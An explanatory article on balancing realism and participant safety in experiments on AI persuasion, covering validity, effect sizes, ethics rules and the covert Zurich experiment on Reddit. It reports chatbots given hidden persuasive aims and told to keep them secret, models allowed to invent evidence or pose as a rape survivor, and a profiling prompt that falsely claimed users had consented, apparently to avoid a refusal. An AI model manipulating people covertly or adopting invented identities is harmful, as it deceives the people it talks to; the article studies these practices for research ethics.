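# Realism versus participant safety in experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

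## Why do realism and participant safety conflict in these experiments?

Experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation measure whether a conversation with an AI system changes what people believe or do. Usually, a volunteer rates a product or a policy, talks to a chatbot for some minutes and then rates it again, while a comparison group talks to a neutral chatbot or reads a fixed text. Some recent experiments give the chatbot a hidden aim, because much of the worry about these systems is about influence that people do not notice. University groups and AI developers both run such studies, and the developers use them to judge the risks of their own models.

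The results of these experiments matter most in situations where manipulation could do serious damage, but researchers are not allowed to let participants be manipulated in those situations.

Suppose a bank's customer has $20,000 in savings and asks the bank's chatbot where to put the money. The customer doesn't know that the operator has instructed the chatbot to promote a fund with high fees and poor prospects. To measure how often such a chatbot would succeed and how much harm it would do, a fully realistic experiment would pick customers at random, give half of them this chatbot and half an honest one, and compare their accounts some years later. The customers would have to invest their own savings, since people may be careless with pretend money. They could not know about the experiment, since that might put them on their guard. Those who took the bad advice would also have to bear the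 loss. If the researchers promised a refund in advance, customers would no longer be risking their own money. A surprise refund would prevent later consequences, such as a postponed retirement, that the researchers wanted to observe.

No ethics board (the committee that reviews research on people) would approve this plan. The customers never agreed to take part, and the researchers cannot shrink the loss without spoiling the measurement, because the loss is what they are measuring. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a low-stakes version of the investment case, run at Google DeepMind with invented funds and a one-dollar bonus. The paper states that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible.

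To keep participants safe, researchers build milder experiments. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 participants to play a user with a set problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget. One of the four options suited the user. The others were a probable scam, an overpriced model with needless features, and a cheap device with a costly subscription. Some participants talked to a chatbot with secret instructions to push one of the bad options. A scoring scheme gave it 100 points for success and none if the participant settled on the good option. These participants moved to harmful options considerably more often than those who talked to a neutral chatbot. But nobody bought anything, so the experiment cannot show whether the same people would have paid for the scam with their own money.

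### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, including by open argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's ability to decide.

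Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. The investment assistant deceives the customer if it invents a record of past returns, but it may also manipulate the customer without causing any false belief, by playing on guilt about not providing for the children. For this reason, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) also treats deception as the narrower category.

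Covert influence is influence whose existence or aim the other person cannot see. It often accompanies manipulation, but either can occur without the other. For example, an assistant might give an accurate and balanced case for a fund while concealing that the assistant's operator earns a commission. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a person's low awareness of the specific ways in which a system is trying to change them, and warns against tying manipulation too closely to it. Real conversations can also mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body.

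Influence can cause process harm, by undermining a person's reasoning, whatever happens next, and outcome harm, by leaving the person worse off. In the investment case, a customer who shrugs off a false deadline ("this offer closes tonight") and buys nothing has suffered only process harm. The same is largely true of a customer whom the assistant tricks into buying a fund that later does well. Outcome harm can also occur without manipulation, for example when someone follows honest advice to cook a child a nutritious meal, unaware of the child's allergy.

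Experimenters can remove most outcome harm by making the loss fictional. Process harm is harder to remove, because a chatbot that uses manipulative tactics on a real person inflicts some of it by definition. Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning it is wrong in itself but other considerations can outweigh that wrong. An ethics board that approves such a study has in effect accepted that other considerations outweigh the wrong of manipulating participants.

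The arrangement also leaves a gap between the evidence and the law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues set their measure of harmful outcomes below that level, mainly because research ethics required it. Their measure can indicate a risk of significant harm, but their data include no cases of it.

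### What "realistic" means

Ecological validity, the usual term for realism in an experiment, is how closely a study's setting, task and stakes resemble the situation the researchers want to learn about. People easily confuse it with three other kinds of validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines for studies of this sort.

An experiment has internal validity if researchers can tell from it what caused the result, for example whether the steered chatbot was the reason participants who talked to it chose the bad fund more often. Random assignment is the main safeguard, though it can fail in ways specific to AI, such as when a company updates the model halfway through the study or when people in the control group quietly use a chatbot of their own.

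Construct validity concerns whether the recorded number captures what researchers want to measure. A participant who shifts from 40 to 70 on a slider may have fallen for a trick or heard a good argument. Because the change could come from either, Akbulut and colleagues call their main measure "persuasive efficacy."

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, places, topics and times. It overlaps with ecological validity, and some psychologists use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. A secret trial with real savings at one Danish bank would have very high ecological validity for that bank's customers, but its results might not hold for people in Brazil. A pretend investment task could produce the same result in twenty countries and still be a poor guide to how people in any of them handle real money.

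The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the phrase "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object behind it, such as the size of an image on the retina and the size of the thing seen. The phrase later took on a broader sense, how well an experiment represents life outside it. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace this change and call the popular concept ill-formed. They object that critics can raise it against nearly any experiment without stating what a better one would look like. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the broader sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and regards both senses as legitimate, because the cues in an experiment determine how well the experiment as a whole represents life outside.

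Holleman and colleagues suggest specifying the context one cares about instead of asking for "more realism" in general. For AI manipulation, the parts of that context that matter most are the topic, the stakes, whether participants know they are being studied, the setting and duration, and the type of participant. Realism in each of these five conflicts with a different protection for participants.

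### Five parts of realism and the protections against them

People talk to chatbots about their debts, illnesses, quarrels and politics, and a manipulator would exploit those topics. Researchers often avoid the most sensitive subjects to protect participants, which makes their experiments less realistic. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with undisclosed incentives, excluded extreme and illegal harms, along with content such as self-harm instructions and explicit threats. Sabour and colleagues chose a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work rather than anything traumatic. It is hard to guess whether such limits lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate people's susceptibility to manipulation. People may defend their deepest convictions more stubbornly than their preferences for products such as fitness trackers. But in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*,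 King (2026) writes for Google DeepMind that users might be more susceptible in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and that the company is still exploring how to test this ethically.

Stakes are what a participant stands to gain or lose from a decision in the study. Researchers protect participants by capping losses, which in practice means using hypothetical choices or small bonuses. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of experiments on how people make decisions with AI, found that 36 of 97 papers mentioned using or varying incentives, largely to make the experiments more realistic. Bonuses give people a reason to pay attention, but they do not reproduce the risk of losing one's savings, because a participant who chooses badly only misses out on part of a small sum that the researchers have just offered.

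Informed consent, a person's voluntary agreement after hearing what matters about the study, makes it harder to keep participants unaware of manipulation. Under certain rules, researchers can withhold some details and still obtain consent. Sabour and colleagues told participants that their study was about personalised AI-assisted decision-making, but the participants still knew they were in an experiment. That could make them warier than they are at home, or more trusting, since they could reasonably assume that a university would not give them a dishonest adviser. Some were certainly alert. In the purchasing task, 13.2% of those who met the plain manipulative chatbot, and 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had a list of psychological tactics, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. None of those with the neutral chatbot did. It is unknown how many would have noticed in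 everyday use, without a questionnaire.

Realistic settings and long studies make it harder to supervise and debrief participants. In a debriefing, researchers tell participants after the study what they hid from them and correct whatever was false. The sooner this happens, the safer it is, which favors one short session on the researchers' own platform. Sabour and colleagues required at least ten turns of conversation per scenario and debriefed everyone straight after the study. But El-Sayed and colleagues treat AI persuasion as a new kind of risk partly because long interactions allow influence in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. A single session leaves out this gradual influence, so it may understate what a companion app could do over a year.

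A controlled setting can also err the other way, by removing an ordinary defence against bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody would discover that the organisations in the study did not exist. This also stopped participants from looking up the advice they were given.

Finally, researchers screen out people who are lonely, ill or desperate, whom a real manipulator would not spare and might well seek out. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition or was undergoing treatment. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem tended to make somewhat more harmful choices in the purchasing task. If that pattern extends to the excluded group, the study's average effect is too low for the whole population, but no one can confirm this from a sample that excludes them.

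These protections can bias results in different directions, so a reader cannot correct every laboratory figure by adjusting it the same way. Researchers can also use some protections without others. They can study people in their ordinary surroundings while telling them about the experiment, or keep the setting artificial and raise the bonus. Each choice makes the experiment more realistic in one respect but either less realistic in another or somewhat riskier.

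### What an artificial experiment can establish

Psychologists argued over how much lost realism matters long before chatbots existed. In the classic defence of artificial experiments, Mook (1983) argues that critics mistake the purpose of many experiments. Researchers are often testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something *can* occur even if it rarely does, with no intention of predicting the outside world from the results.

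Pretend stakes are less of a worry for some findings about how AI manipulation works, because these findings come from comparing groups in the same artificial situation. Sabour and colleagues gave one chatbot only a hidden aim and a second one the same aim plus a catalogue of established psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the first and 41.5% with the second, so the tactics added no detectable effect there. This suggests that a would-be manipulator can simply instruct a chatbot, without any expertise.

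Mook adds that artificiality can sometimes strengthen a conclusion, because an effect that appears under conditions that ought to suppress it is probably robust. If a chatbot sways participants who are on their guard because they know they are in a study, the result is more alarming than the same result from people who suspected nothing. But this argument works only when the artificial conditions make the effect harder to obtain. If they make it easier, as pretend money may, the artificiality counts against the finding. Researchers therefore need to establish whether each safeguard makes the effect harder or easier to obtain before they apply Mook's argument.

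Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified Generalization*, accepts that such existence proofs are sometimes useful, but points out that showing X can cause Y under tightly controlled conditions refutes only the claim that X never causes Y. Such experiments are not designed to estimate how much of the Y in the world comes from X. His main example is stereotype threat, the idea that anxiety about confirming a negative stereotype lowers people's test scores. Hundreds of laboratory experiments supported it, but the effects appear to shrink as the studies become more like real high-stakes tests. Inbar thinks researchers should have started with the real tests and gone to the laboratory afterwards.

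Testing an effect under real stakes is good advice for research on exam anxiety, where researchers may change when an exam form asks for a candidate's sex or race. Researchers studying harmful manipulation mostly can't follow it, because they may not talk strangers out of their savings to measure the effect with real money.

The psychologist Greg Mitchell compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field results drawn from 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). He found a high degree of agreement overall, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. In 30 of the pairs, though, the field result pointed in the opposite direction, and most of these reversals came from social psychology, the branch to which persuasion research largely belongs. Agreement was highest in workplace research, where experimenters tend to copy the details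 of the real setting. Mitchell concluded that researchers have to judge the external validity of each finding separately.

A laboratory result on AI manipulation is decent evidence that a kind of influence is possible and of what drives it, but weak evidence of how often that influence would succeed outside the laboratory or how much harm it would do. King gives a similar warning about Google DeepMind's results, which "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

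### Units of effect

Studies in this field report effect sizes in three main units, and a result that looks small in one can look large in another.

The simplest measure is the difference between two percentages, given in percentage points. In the emotional scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, 42.3% of cases with the manipulative chatbot ended in a shift to a harmful option, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The difference is 29.5 percentage points, or roughly 30 extra harmful shifts per 100 cases.

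An odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it does not. The odds of a harmful shift were 42.3 to 57.7, or about 0.73, with the manipulative chatbot and 12.8 to 87.2, or about 0.15, with the neutral one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and one below 1 means the event became less likely. Harmful shifts were about 3.3 times as frequent with the manipulative chatbot, so an odds ratio of 5 does not mean that five times as many people had one.

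The percentage-point change implied by an odds ratio also depends on how common the choice already is. If half of people would make a choice anyway, an odds ratio of 2 raises that share to 67%, a gain of 17 points. If only 2% would make it, the same odds ratio raises the share to 3.9%, a gain of about 2 points. To convert a laboratory odds ratio into a number of people harmed, researchers must know how common the harmful choice is without the chatbot, and a study with invented products cannot provide that figure.

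For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate a bad fund 5 out of 10 on average after talking to a neutral chatbot and 6 after talking to a steered one, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The effect is then half a standard deviation, usually written *d* = 0.5. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the same one-point difference would give *d* = 0.25. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

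All three units measure a difference from a comparison group, and the groups vary. Sabour and colleagues compared their manipulative chatbots with a neutral chatbot that tried to help. Akbulut and colleagues used on-screen information cards as the comparison, which is a harder test because the cards themselves argued for one side. Effects from the two studies therefore cannot be compared directly, even after conversion into the same unit.

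## What do ethics rules allow when the influence must be hidden?

Telling participants everything about a manipulation experiment can ruin it, because they will expect the manipulation if they know the chatbot's aim and tactics. But people cannot consent to an experiment they know nothing about.

Ethics rules in the United States let researchers hide a study's purpose, or even mislead participants about it, if the study is unlikely to harm them more than everyday life would. A review board can also approve riskier research, but only if participants know the risks. Researchers may therefore secretly influence a choice between fitness trackers, but almost never a decision about someone's savings.

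### The Belmont Report

The American rules grew out of the Belmont Report, which a national commission completed in 1978. It followed the outcry over the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated even after a treatment existed. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* sets out the report's three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

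Respect for persons means letting people choose what happens to them, which requires that they have the relevant information, understand it and are under no undue pressure. A covert-influence study strains this principle twice, because the researchers withhold a fact about the study and then use a chatbot to try to weaken the participant's judgement.

The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure if it is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing. It also says researchers should always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. That rule is awkward to apply when the chatbot is instructed to keep a secret. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, put their chatbot's persuasive instructions under the heading "Private confidential goals",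 and in tests the study's default model did not reveal them when asked. A participant who asked a researcher the same question would be entitled to a true answer, but it is unclear whether the rule covers questions to the chatbot, because the Belmont Report predates such chatbots by decades.

Beneficence means keeping possible harms small and possible benefits large. Trott points out that researchers who justify such a study by the dangers of AI persuasion need a reason to think their own use of it is harmless. The best reply is probably that one conversation about an obscure law, corrected the same day, exposes participants to far less persuasion than a year-long campaign would. But this reply gets weaker as the experiment gets more realistic.

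Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. Being easy to sway is not an acceptable reason to recruit lonely or indebted people. But if studies screen these people out, researchers will have less evidence about them than about anyone else, even though AI manipulation may affect them most.

### The Common Rule

The Common Rule regulates research on people when US federal agencies conduct or fund it, and many universities apply it more widely. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the online Code of Federal Regulations current to 4 June 2026, still lists the January 2017 revision as its source.

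Researchers first need to settle the level of risk, which is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This standard is hard to apply to manipulation, because manipulation is common in daily life. Shoppers already face pushy sales staff and false countdown timers, so a researcher could argue that a shopping chatbot that steers their choices poses only minimal risk. By the same reasoning, more manipulation would count as minimal risk as manipulative chatbots became more common.

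Some low-risk research is exempt from ordinary board review. The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" best fits a short persuasion experiment. According to the regulation, quoted in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, these interventions are brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The investigator must also have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and dividing a nominal amount of cash with someone else.

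The exemption permits deception only if the participants authorise it. In the Social Security Administration's version of the rule, they must agree to take part after learning that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" the nature or purposes of the research. With this authorised deception, participants know that researchers may be hiding something, but not what it is.

An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services considered several cases in guidance the department published (HHS, 2017). In one, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey, knowing that they will learn some aspects of the research only at the end. The researchers then randomly vary whether the restaurant suggests a service charge. The committee would exempt this study. In another, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team eventually rejects every one of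 them. They have also agreed to take part knowing that the researchers are withholding something, but the committee would not exempt the study, because many of them would feel ashamed or humiliated. An exemption therefore requires participants to agree to having information withheld, but their agreement is not sufficient. A study in which a companion chatbot played on participants' loneliness would resemble the dating app study more than the restaurant study.

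The committee also read "brief" narrowly, as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. It considered a study that would play music nightly in nursing-home rooms and ruled out the exemption because of the duration, even though it found the music benign. That reading would exclude any experiment on influence that builds over several days or weeks. The chatbot in the study by Velez and colleagues argued covertly for eight weeks, but the boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. If they relied on this exemption, they read "brief" more broadly than the committee, whose recommendations do not bind them.

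Researchers whose study does not qualify for an exemption can submit it for review. If they want to leave something out of the consent form, or to do without consent altogether, the board has to alter or waive the consent requirements. It may do so only if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
- where they use identifiable private information or specimens, they could not practicably do the work without the identifiers;
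- the waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare; and
- participants will, whenever appropriate, receive further relevant information afterwards.

Researchers who study covert influence can usually show that full disclosure would spoil the experiment. But ethics rules don't allow them to hide the influence if the study poses more than minimal risk to participants, however much the researchers might learn.

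People who do not know they are in a study cannot agree to it, so the exemption does not apply even when the intervention is trivial. The HHS committee gives the example of a study that films pedestrians while someone changes the timing of a Walk signal. Trott criticises an experiment in which researchers had AI accounts argue with unsuspecting Reddit users. Under the US rules, those researchers would have needed a waiver.

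### The psychologists' code

The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

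Unlike the Common Rule's exemption, the code does not require psychologists to warn participants in advance that they may be misled. But it does require them to show that they need the deception, and the exemption has no such test. This matters a good deal for AI persuasion, because a study of how convincing a chatbot's arguments are can often run openly, whereas a study of whether people notice the chatbot's hidden aim can't.

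### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than research ethics, but it can still apply to an experiment. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads that person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Experiments with very small stakes do not meet the harm condition.

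Two exclusions also help researchers. The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing or development on a system before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore probably does not cover a university that builds a steered chatbot for a questionnaire, but it probably would cover a company that steered some users of its commercial assistant as an experiment without telling them.

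The Act has separate rules for testing certain high-risk systems in the real world before they reach the market. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so some political chatbots would fall under these rules. Participants must give informed consent, which the Act defines as agreeing after learning everything about the test that is relevant to their decision to take part. The provider must explain the nature and objectives of the test and the right to leave at any time without giving a reason. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides.

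A hidden persuasive aim seems hard to reconcile with that definition, since many people would surely consider it relevant. The Act has no provision like authorised deception. It makes an exception where asking for consent would prevent the test, but only for law enforcement.

### Why economists ban deception

Experimental economists have a stricter norm than any of these rules, for reasons that have more to do with data than with ethics. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, describes it as an unwritten ban on deception and says that researchers who break it should not expect to publish. The ban covers false statements, but not every failure to explain the whole study. Psychologists often regard deception as necessary and rely on ethical review and debriefing to limit it.

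The economists' main worry is that people who suspect a trick behave differently. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a group gave plainly wrong answers to see whether a participant would go along, and participants who suspected deception were less likely to conform. Deception can also damage other people's research, because someone who learns in a debriefing that the researchers lied may distrust the next study, and workers on online panels complete many studies.

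Collins finds that false statements are common in experiments on how people work with AI. Some of these experiments use no AI. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a "simulated AI" advised participants on replacing ingredients in a meal and was right 75% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI instead of training a model so that they could control its errors.

In other cases the AI exists but the researchers misdescribe it. In 2022, Rastogi and colleagues studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They told participants that their model was 85% accurate, and picked training examples on which this was true. On the full test set its accuracy was 66.5%. In the main task, where they flipped some of its predictions, the advice was right 58.3% of the time. Collins objects that participants who had been given good reason to trust the model were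 not showing a bias when they followed it.

The same objection applies to manipulation experiments. If researchers introduce a steered chatbot as an expert adviser, a participant who follows its advice may be reasonably relying on what the researchers said. The experiment would then measure trust in the researchers as well as susceptibility to the chatbot.

False statements about payoffs could do more lasting damage. Researchers might promise a bonus that depends on how an invented fund performs, then pay everyone the same amount. Participants need not lose out, but those who learn the truth have a reason to doubt the next bonus they are promised, and a bonus motivates only people who believe in it.

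Collins thinks researchers now have less excuse for simulating an AI, since language models have made it easy to use a real one. But using real chatbots does not remove the problem of deception when the study is about their dishonesty. In most of the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the researchers explicitly allowed chatbots to invent evidence. They did not lie to participants about the chatbot being an AI, but a strict economist would probably regard the lies they allowed it to tell as deception by the researchers.

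### What participants read in four studies

Recent studies of covert or misleading chatbots have given participants quite different warnings. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for example, participants knew they would be using AI models but not that some of the models had a political slant. The table compares that study with three others.

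| Study | What the chatbot did | What participants read beforehand | Ethics decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Discussed politics with an undisclosed liberal or conservative slant | They would not learn all aspects of the study in advance | Exempt as a benign behavioural intervention |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Gave everyday advice, in some groups with a hidden incentive | Some details would come only at the end, and there might be mild persuasive language | Reviewed and approved |
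| Costello and colleagues | Argued for or against a conspiracy theory | Information in the study might not be accurate | Exempt |
| Velez and colleagues | Worked arguments about a universal basic income into ordinary conversations | They might encounter persuasive information | Exempt |

Three of the four studies were exempt, including the one in which chatbots could invent evidence for conspiracy theories. Exempt studies do not go through the ordinary review, in which a board would weigh the wrong of manipulating participants against the value of the study, so much of that judgement is left to the researchers. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might still have felt some effect, and say they chose relatively neutral political topics for this reason.

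The study's consent form probably reduced realism the least. Participants learned that the researchers were holding something back "as this could influence the results", but nothing suggested that it involved the chatbot. The wording is close to what the restaurant customers were told in the HHS committee's example. It still raises an ethical problem, because a person who strongly objected to political manipulation could not have known to refuse the study.

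The consent form in *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave participants more information. It listed "mild persuasive language" among the risks and compared the content to everyday online messages, which is close to the Common Rule's standard of minimal risk. Participants also read that they would discuss a "fictional everyday scenario" with the assistant. That phrase may have reduced realism more than the warning about persuasion did, because people have less reason to weigh advice carefully when it is about an invented situation.

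Costello and colleagues' study warned participants that information might be inaccurate. The warning may have had almost no effect on realism, because commercial chatbots carry similar notices and participants who read it were in much the same position as ordinary users. However, it is a weaker form of authorisation because it does not tell people that someone may have instructed the chatbot to mislead them.

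Velez and colleagues list their warning to participants as a limitation of the study, because participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. They cite 2026 research in which perceived political bias made chatbots less persuasive and a short lesson in AI literacy gave people some protection. If the warning worked the same way, the study understated how effective the covert chatbot would be with unsuspecting users.

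Not all the evidence supports this. Fisher and colleagues gave some participants a slanted chatbot, and the 54% of them who said afterwards that it was biased moved towards its position about as much as those who had not noticed. That comparison is weak, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and they warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Recognising a bias during a conversation also differs from expecting one beforehand.

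These studies can't show how much any of the warnings changed the results, because everyone within each study read the same one. Researchers could find out by randomising the consent form. Every participant would agree to some concealment, but only half would also read that the chatbot might try to persuade them. Comparing the two groups would directly estimate how much that warning changes the results.

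## What happened when covert AI persuasion was tested without consent?

Everyone in the studies above knew they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment without telling the participants. Their AI accounts joined debates in a discussion forum on Reddit and argued with users who took them for human. The accounts appeared far more persuasive than ordinary users. But the forum's moderators and many other researchers condemned the experiment, and the team decided not to publish the results.

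The researchers didn't ask for consent because they wanted the experiment to be realistic, but it was less realistic than they claimed. Participants didn't know they were in an experiment, but the design can't show whether that affected the results. The researchers also chose a forum where people ask others to change their minds, unlike most settings where people encounter persuasion.

### How the experiment worked

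The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has nearly four million members. A member posts an opinion, and every direct reply must challenge some part of it. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta" (∆).

In an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers argued that earlier work on AI persuasion lacked ecological validity because it took place in controlled settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being observed. They later told Reddit users that experiments with consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts", according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. They thought the test should be covert because people targeted by a malicious campaign would not be told about it.

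Their software first removed posts that nobody could answer without knowledge of events after 2023, because the models' training data ended around then. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
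- **Community aligned:** the reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

In each condition, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher read the winning reply to check that it was not harmful or unethical. One of the team's accounts then posted it after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes.

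The researchers had not asked the posters whether a model could profile them. Yet they wrote in the profiling model's prompt that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They presumably added this so that the model would not refuse the task.

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the instructions for writing replies barred the models from lying about facts but let them make up a persona with past experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes three accounts, which posed as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a worker at a domestic violence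 shelter. Other accounts posed as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

Such invented identities and experiences were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. It found that 42.9% of the comments made a first-person claim to some identity and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked a sample of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. The identity category covers any demographic, professional or personal claim, so many of the inventions were probably milder than the ones that made the news, though still false, because a language model has no job or personal history.

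The human check did not stop a comment in which the AI posed as a rape survivor. A reviewer looking for harmful content could easily approve it, because the text is not abusive or dangerous and would be unobjectionable if a real survivor had written it.

### The results

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They excluded deleted posts, which left 478 for analysis. The table gives the share of replies that earned a delta, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data), and where that share would rank among users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year.

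| Who wrote the reply | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th percentile |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th percentile |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th percentile |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% | – |

The AI replies did roughly three to six times as well as the human ones. The personalised replies ranked in the 98th percentile among experts, meaning users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The researchers wrote that this approached "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks".

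Profiling the posters intruded on their privacy more than any other step, but it brought no detectable benefit and contributed almost nothing to the main finding. The personalised replies beat the generic ones by about one percentage point, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. With perhaps 160 posts in each group, the experiment could have missed a real advantage of several points.

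### How realistic was the test?

Unlike questionnaire ratings, deltas are awarded voluntarily and without pay as people use the forum normally. However, they are a loose measure of persuasion. In an example from the abstract, a poster discussing higher pay for teachers of in-demand subjects gave a commenter a delta for raising "factors that I previously ignored", but could still have supported the policy. A delta doesn't show how far the poster's view moved or whether the change lasted until the next day, and because deltas are public, some people may award them out of courtesy. Nobody can therefore convert the 18% into a shift on an attitude scale or compare it with the laboratory results.

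The deleted posts are a bigger problem, because they made up 55% of the total. Posters may delete a thread because it went badly, and someone annoyed by the replies is unlikely to have awarded a delta, so the remaining posts may overstate the AI's success rate. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the 478 remaining posts led to a delta for the AI account. If none of the 583 deleted posts had led to one, the overall rate would have been 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%.

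The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a separate count of 137 deltas for the accounts' 1,783 comments, a similar rate of 7.7%. Either figure is more than twice the human rate of 3%, which would also fall if it left out deleted posts. So the AI accounts probably had an advantage, but its reported size depends heavily on which posts are counted.

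The result also depends on the comparison group. The human figure covers all direct replies to a post, including offhand ones, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 attempts. The ranking against frequent commenters is a better comparison, and the AI accounts still did very well. But human users choose which posts to answer, and the researchers do not report applying their filter for recent events to the human replies. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) also criticises the lack of controls for trolls and other bots. Some of the "human" commenters may have been using AI, and some of the posters may not have been people.

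The experiment had high ecological validity for debates on r/ChangeMyView, but its external validity beyond them is doubtful. The researchers defended it to the moderators as "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". The posters' invitation to argue strengthens the ethical case but weakens the claim to realism, because a covert political campaign would mostly target people who had not invited arguments. The accounts also argued against whatever each poster believed, while a campaign would push everyone towards the same conclusion.

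Secrecy was the reason for running the experiment without consent, but the results provide little evidence of how secrecy affected persuasion. Every AI reply was covert, so there were no openly labelled replies for comparison, and these might have earned fewer deltas or just as many. The researchers did not randomise the invented identities either, so nobody can tell whether a false life story made a reply more convincing. Readers cannot work this out from the released archive, because it does not record which condition each comment belonged to.

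The experiment produced evidence that a laboratory could not about whether covert AI accounts would be detected. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But according to Ho, Reddit's own systems "shadow-banned" 21 of the team's 34 initial accounts within two weeks, so the accounts could still post but other people couldn't see the posts. A real campaign would face the same obstacle, and an estimate based only on the surviving accounts leaves it out.

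### From ethics review to withdrawal

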